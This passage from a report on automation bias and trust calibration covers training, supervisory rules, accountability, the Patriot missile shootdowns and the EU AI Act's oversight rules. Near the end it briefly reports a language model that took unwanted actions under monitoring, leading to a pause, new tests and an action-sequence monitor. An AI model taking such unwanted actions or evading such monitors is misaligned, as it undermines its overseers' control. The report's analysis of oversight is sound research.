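| A wrong picture of the system | The operator wrongly predicts what the system will do next, and their reliance errors cluster in particular conditions, such as fog. |
| A hidden change in reliability | Reliance suited the system until a certain date, and records show that its accuracy changed then, perhaps after a software update. |
| Workload and divided attention | Errors increase in busy periods and mostly disappear when the operator has only one task, while stated trust stays the same. |
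| Low or high self-confidence | The operator's estimate of their own accuracy without the aid is well below or above their tested accuracy. |
| Pressure from rules or incentives | People with different levels of trust behave alike, and their behaviour changes when a rule, target or penalty changes. |
| A system that really is unreliable | Tests under working conditions show that the system does worse than its supplier claimed, or worse than the operator does alone. |

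Testing the system first makes sense, because an investigator can't tell whether an operator's trust is too low without knowing what the system can do. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, cite a meta-analysis in which automation that was less than 70% reliable was worse than no automation. That figure is only a rough guide, since a 65% reliable aid could still help someone who is right half the time without it. The investigator should also test the system separately in each set of working conditions.

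High self-confidence is easy to mistake for distrust. Suppose an operator correctly believes that an aid is right 80% of the time, but thinks their own judgment is right 90% of the time when they score 70% in tests. They will reject a lot of good advice even though their trust in the aid is calibrated. Raising that trust would not help unless it went above 90%, which would be too high. The operator needs to learn how accurate they are without the aid, and an investigator who asked only about the aid would miss their overconfidence.

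Workload can make people rely on a system they know to be poor. Balfe and colleagues describe experiments with the simulated pasteurisation plant in which some participants used unreliable automation during faults because they could not manage the plant by hand. The effort of checking can have a similar effect. Raees and Papangelis describe research in which people over-relied on AI less when a correct answer mattered more to them, for example with an email to their boss rather than a judgement of a tweet's mood. An investigator can test for this by giving people more time or a better reason to check. If over-reliance falls, they probably knew that checking was worthwhile and had been saving effort.

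An employee who distrusts a system may still have to use it, so rules can completely separate trust from reliance. Private interviews might reveal the distrust, but a change of policy gives stronger evidence, especially if it reaches some teams before others. When a system's reliability changes without its operator noticing, trust and reliability also need to be compared over time. Trust lags behind performance, so a questionnaire given soon after a system deteriorates would make its operator look like someone who tends to trust too much. Comparing the date of the questionnaire with the date of the deterioration shows that the operator's trust was reasonable until the system changed.

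### Railway signallers and automatic route setting

None of the 96 studies in Wischnewski and colleagues' survey took place in the field, but Balfe and colleagues observed UK railway signallers at work with Automated Route Setting (ARS). ARS sets routes for trains according to the timetable and determines which goes first when some are running late. Signallers monitor it, and can set a route before it does, block it from a section of track or switch it off. ARS does not show which route it will set next, so signallers have to predict what it will do to decide whether to step in.

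The researchers watched 21 signallers in 24 sessions of 90 minutes and noted every five seconds what each was doing. All the signallers had used ARS for at least five years. Some spent 1% of the session intervening and others as much as 19%, although signallers observed at the same workstation had almost identical traffic. Each signaller then rated 19 statements about ARS, such as "I understand how ARS works".

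Balfe and colleagues had 19 usable sets of answers, and compared the eight signallers who intervened least for their workstation with the five who intervened most. Those who intervened least reported more trust in ARS and a better understanding of how it worked and why it made its decisions. The groups did not differ significantly in how competent they thought ARS was. The researchers conclude that understanding may matter more than competence in real safety-critical systems, where the automation is already reliable and the operators are highly trained.

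The study's design helps rule out some of the other causes. Differences in traffic cannot explain much, because the comparison was between people at the same workstation. Disruption cannot explain much either, because most sessions ran smoothly and the researchers left out two that did not. Most signallers thought ARS was less capable than they were, but those who intervened often did not clearly differ from the rest in this view. The comparison included only 13 people, though, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

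The case for understanding as the cause is weaker than the title suggests. The researchers compared responses to 19 statements across three kinds of activity, so about three significant differences would be likely by chance, and they found nine. One of the nine is odd because signallers who intervened less were more inclined to agree that ARS "gives explicit information on its intended actions", although it does not show the route it is about to set. They may have answered most questions favourably because they liked the system, which could also have raised their ratings of their own understanding. Nobody tested whether they understood it better. One signaller also behaved very differently in two sessions at the same workstation, both on days when it was reportedly running smoothly, so a single session is not a reliable guide to how a person works.

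Balfe and colleagues treat interventions as disuse, but they did not establish what ARS would have done if left alone. The signallers agreed that ARS worked well in normal conditions but strongly disagreed that it did during disruption. An experienced signaller who steps in early to prevent a delay may be making good use of a limited system.

Two further tests could settle the matter. Signallers could predict the next route ARS would set, which would measure their understanding directly. Engineers could replay the same traffic with ARS working alone to see whether the interventions had reduced delays. If the signallers who intervened most predicted poorly and saved no time, they would probably benefit from a better picture of how ARS works. If they predicted well and prevented delays, their trust would need no repair, and it would be better to improve ARS.

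## Training people to expect the right errors

A railway signaller who cannot predict which route the automation will set next lacks knowledge that a trainer could supply. Ordinary training often leaves it out, because courses tend to describe the controls and displays without teaching operators when to use the automation. A better course can change how operators understand the system, so that they expect errors in fog but few in clear weather. It can also build the habit of checking independent information before acting, and teach operators to recognise a wrong answer and do the job without the automation.

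An operator who has only some of these may gain little, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that checking a recommendation takes one minute, that acting on a wrong one costs ten minutes, and that a check catches 80% of wrong recommendations. In fog, where the aid from the earlier example is wrong 40% of the time, each check saves an average of

40% × 80% × 10 minutes = 3.2 minutes,

which is well worth the minute it takes. In clear weather, where the aid is wrong 10% of the time, a check saves only 0.8 minutes, so it isn't quite worth making. Now suppose the operator is bad at reading the evidence, and their checks catch only 20% of wrong recommendations. A check then saves just 0.8 minutes even in fog. This operator has a good reason to skip checks, and urging them to check more would waste their time until someone taught them what a wrong answer looks like.

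### Warnings compared with practice

The simplest training is a warning that the system sometimes fails, while a more demanding kind lets trainees experience failures during practice. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared the two using a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and listed the repair steps. Operators could check the aid by clicking to see tank levels, gas flows and recent trends, but each reading disappeared after ten seconds. They also had two side tasks.

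The analysis included 23 engineering students, who first spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand. On another day, they practised with the aid on ten faults, after a warning that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half the students, the aid worked perfectly during practice. For the others, it missed two of the ten faults, and after each 20-minute block the experimenter told them how well they had detected faults themselves.

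A 100-minute test with 14 faults followed. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Warning only | Warning and missed faults in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while no alarm was showing | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
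| Relevant readings opened before starting a repair | about 60% | about 60% |
| Carried out the wrong repair at the end | about 74% | about 74% |

The warning alone left most students unprepared for the first missed fault. By the second, they had almost caught up with the other group, so they seem to have learned from one miss on the job what the others had learned in practice. In a real plant, that first miss might cause an accident, so it is safer for people to experience it in practice. The groups were very small, though. The percentages for the first miss fit eight people out of ten and two out of eleven. Every student received the warning, so the experiment also cannot show whether a warning is better than nothing.

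Practice with missed alarms did not protect students from the wrong diagnosis. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, which Bahner and colleagues describe, the aid gave false diagnoses during practice. Trainees later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only received a warning, but they did not look around any more than the others when no alarm was showing. In both experiments, people became more careful about the function they had seen fail and trusted the other as much as before.

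It is usually an advantage when people trust each of a system's functions separately, but here it limits how far a lesson about one function carries over to the others. Bahner and colleagues conclude that trainees should experience failures of every main function. A course on this aid would need to include missed faults and false diagnoses, and probably also correct diagnoses followed by wrong repair steps.

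The wrong diagnosis also exposed a problem of skill. On the first nine faults, students who later caught it had opened 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who carried out the wrong repair. More checking would therefore have helped many in the second group. However, a fifth of that group had opened every reading they needed to prove the diagnosis wrong. They may have looked at the numbers without taking them in, or explained away the ones that didn't fit. A trainer could ask trainees, before they open any readings, which values would contradict the diagnosis.

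It is harder to decide how many failures to include. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a similar aid before it failed, and whether the failure was their first or second. They found that failures affected people more strongly than good performance did. A few staged failures should therefore be enough to make an impression, but that impression may be too strong. Bahner's trainees saw the aid miss a fifth of all faults. If the real aid missed one in a thousand, a trainee who took the practice session as typical would badly under-trust it. Trainers can try to avoid this by using staged failures to teach what a failure looks like and how to respond, and the system's actual records to teach how often failures happen. It is an open question whether trainees can keep the two lessons separate.

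### Drone teams with an unreliable pilot

Knowing that a system will fail doesn't help much if people don't know what to do next. In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) studied 30 teams that flew a simulated drone to photograph targets. Each team had a navigator, a photographer and a pilot. The navigator and photographer believed the pilot was a computer program with limited language. It was actually a person in another room following a script, so the researchers could stage failures when they wanted.

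Ten teams received ordinary training, with half an hour of slides and a 40-minute practice mission. Another ten received a version designed to calibrate their trust. These teams read in their slides that the pilot was "still in development" and prone to mistakes, and that they should be persistent with it. During practice, the pilot was slow to reply, and a researcher prompted them to send their message again.

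The last ten teams received coordination training, in which the pilot set an example by waiting only 20 seconds before sending or requesting late information, compared with 60 seconds in the other versions. The researchers hoped that its teammates would learn to share information early and keep doing so after the pilot returned to its slower script.

All the teams then flew five missions. The first went smoothly, but each of the others included two failures. Some affected the equipment, as when the photographer's flight data disappeared and a teammate had to supply it. Others affected the pilot, which misunderstood messages or flew at the wrong speed and height. In the last mission, a simulated attacker hijacked the drone, which headed for an enemy position while the pilot reported that it was on course.

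| Outcome | Calibration training, compared with ordinary training | Coordination training, compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Overcoming the pilot's failures | No clear improvement | Better |
| Overcoming equipment failures | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Efficiency in photographing targets | No clear difference | Better |
| Sharing information before anyone asked | No clear difference | Better |
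| Agreement with "I trusted the pilot" after the last mission | Higher | No clear difference |

Calibration training changed trust without improving performance, and coordination training did the reverse. Johnson and colleagues suggest that calibration training did not improve performance because only the pilot could fly the drone. Even a team that judged more accurately when to trust the pilot had to keep working with it or give up on the target. The same training might have more effect in a job where people can take over by hand, but this experiment could not test that.

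It is also doubtful that the training calibrated anyone's trust. Trust ratings in the teams with calibration training stayed about the same between the two questionnaires. Johnson and colleagues infer that these teams had expected failures and were less shaken by them. But they did not measure how much trust the pilot deserved. The pilot had failed in every mission after the first, so teams whose trust fell may have judged it more accurately. Scores on a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and benevolence did not differ significantly between the types of training.

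The advice to persist also suits misunderstandings better than false reports. When the pilot misunderstood a message, the team needed to keep sending the correct information until it understood. But when the pilot reported a false course, giving it another chance was dangerous, and the team had to stop believing it and alert an outside intelligence contact. Trainees therefore need to learn how to tell the two failures apart.

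Coordination training unexpectedly helped teams overcome the pilot's failures. The researchers had designed it for equipment failures, where it made no clear difference, and had expected calibration training to help with the pilot's failures. Because the result contradicts their predictions, it needs repeating before anyone builds a course on it. Their explanation is plausible, however. Overcoming the pilot's failures mostly required prompt, accurate messages, which the teams had practised. Equipment failures required them to find new routes for information, such as through a teammate who did not normally pass it on, but they had practised only one routine. Earlier research on all-human teams found that training with unexpected disruptions prepared them for new conditions, so that design may work better for equipment failures.

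### Judging one recommendation at a time

Training can also teach people to judge each recommendation on its merits. Cohen, Parasuraman, Serfaty and Andes describe such a strategy in *Trust in decision aids* (1997). They treat trust as an estimate of how likely the aid is to be right in the current situation, which the user revises as more information arrives. The user can then accept the advice, reject it or verify it, depending on the estimate, the time available and how serious a mistake would be.

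The fog example shows how such an estimate would change. Before looking outside, the operator expects the aid to be right 80% of the time, which is its overall record. The weather changes this to 90% or 60%. The operator then checks an independent reading. Suppose this reading contradicts 80% of the aid's wrong answers but also, by mistake, 5% of its right ones. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, the chance that the aid is right becomes:

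| Weather | Before the check | If the reading agrees | If the reading contradicts the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 98% | 36% |
| Fog | 60% | 88% | 9% |

Operators need to learn the general pattern of this calculation, though they don't need to do it at work. If a check contradicts the aid, they should doubt the aid even in clear weather, when they would otherwise trust it. If a check agrees with the aid in fog, the aid is almost as believable as it is in clear weather without a check. An operator who has learned only that the aid is "good in clear weather" might ignore a contradiction, much as some of Bahner's students followed the wrong diagnosis despite having the evidence in front of them.

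In practice sessions, trainees could give their own answer, see the aid's recommendation, decide what to do and then learn the correct answer. The aid should be right in some cases and wrong in others in both kinds of weather. If it were wrong in every difficult case, trainees could score well by rejecting its advice whenever a case looked difficult, and would learn to reject good advice. Trainers should therefore count instances of both over-reliance and under-reliance before and after the course.

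This approach depends on someone knowing which conditions have more errors. For example, engineers can test an aid in fog and give trainees the results. If errors seem to occur at random, trainees can learn only the average error rate and how to check the aid's output.

### Explanations can cure too much under-trust

When operators distrust a good system, trainers may want to explain why it makes errors. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports tests of this with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. Students who saw an automated aid make errors distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had told them why it might err. The explanation increased their trust in the aid and their reliance on it, even when that trust was unwarranted.

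Suppose two groups have each seen an aid make mistakes and now expect it to be right half the time. One group's aid is actually right 90% of the time and the other's 60%. Everyone is right 70% of the time alone, so both groups ignore their aids and score 70%. After a trainer explains the errors, both groups expect their aids to be right 75% of the time and start following them. The first group's score rises to 90%, but the second group's falls to 60%. A trainer who measured only trust would see the same rise in both groups and count both as successes.

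Before trying to correct under-trust, trainers should find out whether the system would outperform the operators in the conditions where they reject it. The advance information that steadied drivers' trust in the Ulm simulator should likewise be checked against the car's actual performance.

An explanation is more likely to improve calibration if it helps people predict errors. Drivers who are told that the sensor can mistake a white lorry for an obstacle know what to look out for. Telling them that it sometimes makes mistakes because no sensor is perfect could excuse any error, and gives them no reason to trust the car less on one stretch of road than another. Trainers can test an explanation by showing people new situations and asking where they expect the system to fail. If the explanation has raised trust but people predict no better than before, it has probably only reassured them.

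Some operators reject the aid because they overrate their own accuracy. Practice in which they answer first and then see their score beside the aid's would correct that belief directly, but explaining the aid to them won't help.

### Physicians using a language model

Users of language models face a version of the same problem with fewer warning signs, since a wrong answer may be as fluent as a right one. In a 2025 randomised trial, Qazi and colleagues asked physicians already trained in the use of AI to diagnose written cases with advice from a language model. The researchers planted errors in some of the advice given to one group, and that group made less accurate diagnoses than the group whose advice contained no planted errors.

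The trial is strong evidence that trained professionals can still follow a model's wrong advice, but much weaker evidence about the value of training, because both groups were trained. Suppose wrong advice lowered trained physicians' accuracy by ten points. If it would have lowered untrained physicians' accuracy by 20 points, the training halved the loss, but if it would have lowered theirs by ten as well, the training did nothing. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to training or no training, then give some in each group correct advice and others advice with errors.

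Trainees in such a trial could practise on planted errors instead of only being told that models make them. If the results from process control carry over, the kind of error they practise on will matter. A physician who has learned to catch an invented fact in a model's summary may still not notice that the summary leaves out a drug allergy. Physicians can find an invented fact, which is like a false diagnosis from Bahner's aid, by checking what is on the page. An omission is more like a missed alarm, because they have to go back to the patient's record to find it even though nothing on the page looks wrong. Practice should include both kinds of error, along with enough correct answers that physicians don't learn to reject useful advice.

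### When training is the wrong remedy

In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as beginners. They also found that simple practice does not overcome complacency, meaning poor monitoring of automation that usually works. Practice did cut the share of students who overlooked the first missed alarm from 80% to 18%, but 18% is still a lot if the missed fault could kill someone. Training can reduce these errors, but a safety case that relies on it to eliminate them is unsound.

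Complacency appears when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Training people to check more adds to that competition. Bahner's students opened about a third more readings per minute after practising with missed alarms. Operators with time to spare can manage this, but those who are already too busy will have to drop the extra checks or neglect something else, so removing one of their tasks would help them more than training.

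Suppose an aid is wrong once in 10,000 cases and a check catches 80% of its errors. An operator would have to make 12,500 checks, on average, to catch one error. Checking every case is therefore worthwhile only if the harm from an error is more than 12,500 times the burden of a check. If the error would be catastrophic, the checks might be justified, but few people could stay alert through thousands of them. A better safeguard would be a second, independent sensor that triggers an alarm when its reading differs from the first sensor's. Training would still be useful for teaching operators how to respond to that alarm, since they will almost never get to practise on a real one.

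Training can go out of date when a system's reliability changes quickly, because a course describes the system as it was when the course was written. Take the operator who is right 75% of the time alone and has learned to use the aid only in clear weather, which raises their score to 85%. An update then makes the aid 85% accurate in fog. The operator could now score 88% by following it in all weather, but they have learned to ignore it in fog, so the training now causes disuse. If an update instead made the aid worse in clear weather, the same training would cause misuse. Language models make this problem especially awkward, since a supplier can replace one within months. General checking skills should stay useful for longer than a list of one version's weaknesses, but users also need current information about the version they are using.

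In the memory model of Lebiere and colleagues, old experiences count for less than recent ones. Suppose a trainee sees ten cases in one session, two of them failures, and expects failure according to the share of failures in what they remember, weighted by the strength of each memory. The next day they expect the aid to fail 20% of the time. If they then see it succeed once a day, and memory fades at the rate used in the earlier example, this falls to about 7.5% after ten days and 1% after a hundred. A second session like the first would then raise it to about 8%.

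Some of this fading is useful. If the aid fails 1% of the time, an operator who expected failures 20% of the time expected far too many, and ordinary work has corrected that. But the operator may also be forgetting what a failure looks like and how to take over. Operators need to know both, however rarely the aid fails. Refresher courses should therefore give most of their time to recognising failures and working by hand, and test whether people still have these skills.

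## Supervisory direction: rules, accountability and limits on use

A supervisor can change how operators use a system the same day by telling them when its use is required, optional or prohibited. Training takes time to change what operators believe, and they may forget what they learned. Supervisors can also require checks, decide which results operators are accountable for, and suspend a system. These measures directly change operators' reliance on the system, even if their trust in it stays the same.

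A supervisor could tell operators to follow the aid in clear weather and ignore it in fog, where it works less well. This rule would give both the weaker and the stronger operator their best possible result, even if they still expected the aid to be equally reliable in fog. Making the aid compulsory in all weather would lower the stronger operator's score from 85% to 80%, and banning it entirely would lower the weaker operator's from 80% to 75%.

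Whoever writes the weather rule must know how the aid performs in each condition, and the operators must be able to tell which condition they are in. If the supervisor withdrew the rule, the operators would probably go back to their old habits, because their beliefs about the aid would not have changed.

### Orders to check and a second pair of eyes

People can rely on an aid too much even when they underrate it. In *Automation*, a report on research for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simple simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

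Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions. Yet on average they thought the aid announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, so a warning that it was worse than they believed would have been false.

In a second experiment, Skitka tested several ways of getting people to check an aid's instructions against the instruments, using 144 students, 48 of them working alone and the rest in pairs. Some were told that they could check, and others that they must. A third group was told that they must check and was also taught about the two errors people tend to make with such aids, which are missing what the aid misses and following it when it is wrong. For half of all participants, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with every instruction.

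| What students heard | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid | 3.84 |
| They must check the aid | 3.31 |
| They must check the aid, and people tend to make these two errors | 2.59 |

Only explaining the errors made a significant difference. The order to check may have helped a little, since its average falls between the other two, but this could be due to chance. The "Verify" prompt had no effect. Even the best group followed more than two fifths of the wrong instructions.

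None of these measures reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed, which averaged 1.85 out of six. An order to verify the aid's instructions could hardly have helped, because the aid gave none during these events. The third group had also been told to watch the instruments when the aid was silent, but still missed about as many events as the others.

Working in pairs did not help either, as pairs missed no fewer unannounced events than people working alone. If each person had missed 31% of the events (1.85 out of six) independently of the other, both would have missed the same event only about 10% of the time (0.6 out of six). In their journal article on crews, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same result for wrong instructions.

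The division of work explains part of this. Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring, but only the "pilot" pressed the buttons, while the "co-pilot" also had 75 multiplication problems to solve. To stop a wrong response, the co-pilot had to look up from the arithmetic, notice the conflict and speak before the pilot acted. Both also had the same aid, so when it was silent, both could be reassured at once.

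Skitka also discusses social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort in a group than alone. In a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski, groups of three watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. A parallel NASA study found automation bias in crews of professional pilots too. It had no solo pilots for comparison, so it cannot show whether the second pilot helped.

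A supervisor who adds a second person therefore needs to make the two checks independent. The second person could work from a different instrument, or record a judgement before seeing the aid's answer or the first person's. Both people should also have enough time for their checks.

### Deciding what operators answer for

People who have to answer for a decision have a reason to check it, but an aid can weaken that reason. In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over some of their responsibility tended to follow more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). Cummings's *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* raises a similar concern about military systems, where a weaker sense of responsibility could matter a great deal.

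Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less of this bias. The type of accountability probably matters, because checking the automation's output takes time and people accountable only for speed would have a reason to skip it.

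Holding people accountable worked less well with professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, had airline pilots fly simulated flights on which the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable did not significantly affect their performance, but those who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, also found that people who saw themselves as accountable showed less bias.

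Careful pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, so the link between the two does not show that a supervisor can produce either. Mosier and colleagues also found this link only when they looked back through their data, so it needs a separate test. Students and pilots may have differed because pilots already answer to their airline and passengers, so an experimenter's demands add little, whereas students in a laboratory normally answer to nobody.

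Accountability may matter most when a decision aid is unreliable. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 students identified friends and enemies in simulated combat, using an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, except when they were accountable for their decisions. This result fits the experimenters' expectation that accountability would curb excessive compliance with the aid.

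Accountability can also change behaviour without improving calibration. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins asked 40 people to manage resources alongside an AI agent and told half of them that they would have to justify their strategy. The accountable participants shared more, but whether that was wise depends on how much the agent deserved.

People who expect to be judged may also choose whatever their judge would prefer. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, note that guessing at a third party's preferences can make decisions worse. Suppose an operator is right 90% of the time on a certain kind of case and knows that the aid is right only 80% of the time. Their manager gives three points of blame for an error made by overriding the aid, but only one point for an error made by following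 it. On average, overriding costs the operator

10% × 3 = 0.3 points,

while following the aid costs

20% × 1 = 0.2 points.

The operator avoids blame by following the aid, although this doubles the chance of an error. An investigator reading the log would see over-reliance and might order a course on the aid's weaknesses, which this operator already knows. The manager could remove the problem by blaming operators equally for errors made by following the aid or overriding it, or by judging whether the operator looked at the evidence available at the time.

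### The Patriot missile system in 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the Army's rules for using it changed over more than 30 years. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on the system for most of that time.

Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were few other objects it could hit. Patriot works lower down, in crowded skies where it can more easily misidentify an object. When the Army first deployed Patriot in the 1980s, it therefore issued guidance instructing crews not to use automatic mode.

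The 1991 Gulf War changed that practice. Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for operators to control every step, so crews switched to automatic mode. After the war, in Hawley's account, the Army began to trust the system without question. It also cut training and put less experienced people in the crews. In 1992 Hawley warned in a paper about the dangers of relying on automatic mode, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

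During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and, days later, an American F-18. We Are The Mighty, a military news site, reports that the shootdowns killed three airmen. Patriot had classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on its radar, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence.

After the first shoot-down, commanders ordered units to keep their launchers on standby to give themselves a second look before Patriot fired. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted only to prepare, but the units were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the nonexistent target and found the F-18 instead.

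The standby rule failed because the order that prepared a launcher also removed the last barrier to firing. The rule provided a second check only if the officer remembered, when he was busiest, which mode his units were in. Semi-automatic mode would have kept a separate decision to fire, but it would have taken time that crews might not have against a real ballistic missile.

An Army board recommended formally reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the board knew the outcome and the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them. A reprimand might make the next officer more cautious, but it would not change the effect of the word "ready" in automatic mode.

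Hawley argues that the Army needed to change training and command together. In Hawley's view, crews should learn from experience when to trust Patriot. They should practise on difficult cases instead of repeating drills, and stay in the job long enough to become expert. The Army made some of these changes. It accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added oversight of decisions to fire, and taught crews how to question the system's identification of a target. But it did not lengthen training much, and still moved people on before they had mastered the work. Similar incidents continued in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

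Hawley's explanation carries more weight than one devised after the accidents because he gave his warning in 1992, before they happened. But he is judging an argument he took part in, and no comparable force followed his advice from the start. Ding (2024) attributes more of the cause to earlier software choices by senior procurement officials and contractors. Hawley partly agrees, since he criticises automatic mode for giving operators few points at which to influence an engagement. If the software left crews with too little control, better orders could only partly compensate.

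### Suspending a system and bringing it back

After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each engagement. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of combat use, because a ballistic missile could arrive before permission did. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction did no harm, but the Air Force could not have known that none would come. The restriction was still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

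The ban prevented further misuse by causing disuse. Skitka's first experiment gives a rough measure of this trade-off. Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 out of 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. Removing the aid would have prevented most of the misses it caused, but reduced correct responses by five overall. That could still be worthwhile if the missed events were much more serious than the others. Banning an aid only in the conditions where it fails would lose fewer correct responses, provided those conditions are known.

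A more recent suspension included a plan for restoring access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that could work alone on a problem for long periods. A limited number of staff used it under monitoring, and it took unwanted actions that OpenAI's tests had not predicted. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to keep following instructions for longer, let users see more of what the model was doing, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions and can pause the work.

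Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks after access resumed.

This is the company's own account, without figures for how many actions the monitor caught or how often staff used the model. Replaying old failures mainly tests the safeguards against problems OpenAI already knew about. The clean period afterwards is useful evidence about new problems only if staff used the model enough. A system that fails seriously in one session out of 100 would still get through 100 sessions without a serious failure 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). That chance falls to 5% after about 300 sessions. An organisation can therefore require a set number of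 clean sessions before it restores wider access, instead of waiting until people feel comfortable again.

Suspending a system does little to correct individual users' trust in it. Those who trusted it too much may return with the same expectations, or higher ones if they assume the engineers fixed everything. Others may avoid it for good because they saw it withdrawn. Supervisors who restore a system should tell users what failed, what changed and which uses remain off limits.

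### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias in its rules on human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Under the text as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, suppliers must provide these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to understand the systems' capacities and limits, and to keep in mind that people may follow the output without thinking or trust it too much.

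This duty does not apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. The National Law Review reports that the amendment came into force on 27 July 2026 and that stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027. Leaseurope, a leasing trade association, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for systems built into products.

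In Skitka's crew experiment, students who learned about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions, which gives some support for making people aware of it. But the session was short and came right after the explanation, and the students missed just as many unannounced events. A notice in a manual would probably help less, especially after months of use.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the law for placing this duty on suppliers. They think it neglects how the system's design and the setting in which people use it can cause the bias. For example, a bank that gives its staff 30 seconds for each loan application can undo the effect of any warning from the supplier. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. An inspector who confirms that the supplier provided a warning still can't see whether a tired employee remembers it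 at the end of a shift.

Article 14 is more concrete about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. In most cases, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Separate checks matter because a second person added little in Skitka's pairs. Two officers who look at the same match on the same screen, knowing that the system found it, may still make the same mistake.

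### Compelled use and orders to stay alert

Employers sometimes respond to under-trust by making a system compulsory. Logged use then rises to 100%, whatever staff think of the system. A clerk who distrusts an AI summary may open it as required and still read the whole file, so the employer pays for the system and saves no time. Compulsion also prevents employers from seeing a sudden rise in refusals, which might show that an update had made the summaries worse. Employers can keep this warning by letting staff set the system aside when they give a reason, and then checking whether the reasons were good.

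Requiring close supervision of every action can also cause under-use. Hawley points out that operators who distrust the automation and insist on controlling each engagement could be overwhelmed if many ballistic missiles attack at once. A rule written for crowded skies, where the main danger is shooting down a friendly aircraft, would be wrong for such an attack.

Many organisations leave the automation running and order someone to watch it. After the 2003 shoot-downs, Major General Michael Vane asked Hawley's laboratory, "How do you establish vigilance at the proper time?" Vane described the job as almost 24 hours of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley's answer is that people cannot stay highly alert for long while nothing happens, and when something does happen, they need time to understand it before they can usefully step in. He considers it unreasonable in many respects to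 expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

Such an order can still satisfy a rule on paper. US policy had long required "positive human control" of systems like Patriot, but Hawley found that nobody had clearly defined the term and that, in practice, having a person at the controls could be enough. He considers a system with a badly trained crew effectively fully automated. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar warning from the researcher Johannes Walter that too many people treat human oversight as a cure-all.

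Supervisors can give a more definite instruction, such as to compare two named instruments every ten minutes and write down both readings. The operator then knows exactly what to do, and there is a record of whether they did it. The checks would catch only faults that show up in those readings and last until the next check.

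## Transparent displays: showing confidence, reasons and limits

A transparent display could show UK railway signallers what their automation is about to do, so that they could judge each case as it arises. Training could help them predict which route the automation will set next, and a rule could specify when they should step in, but neither would show them its next action.

### Four kinds of information

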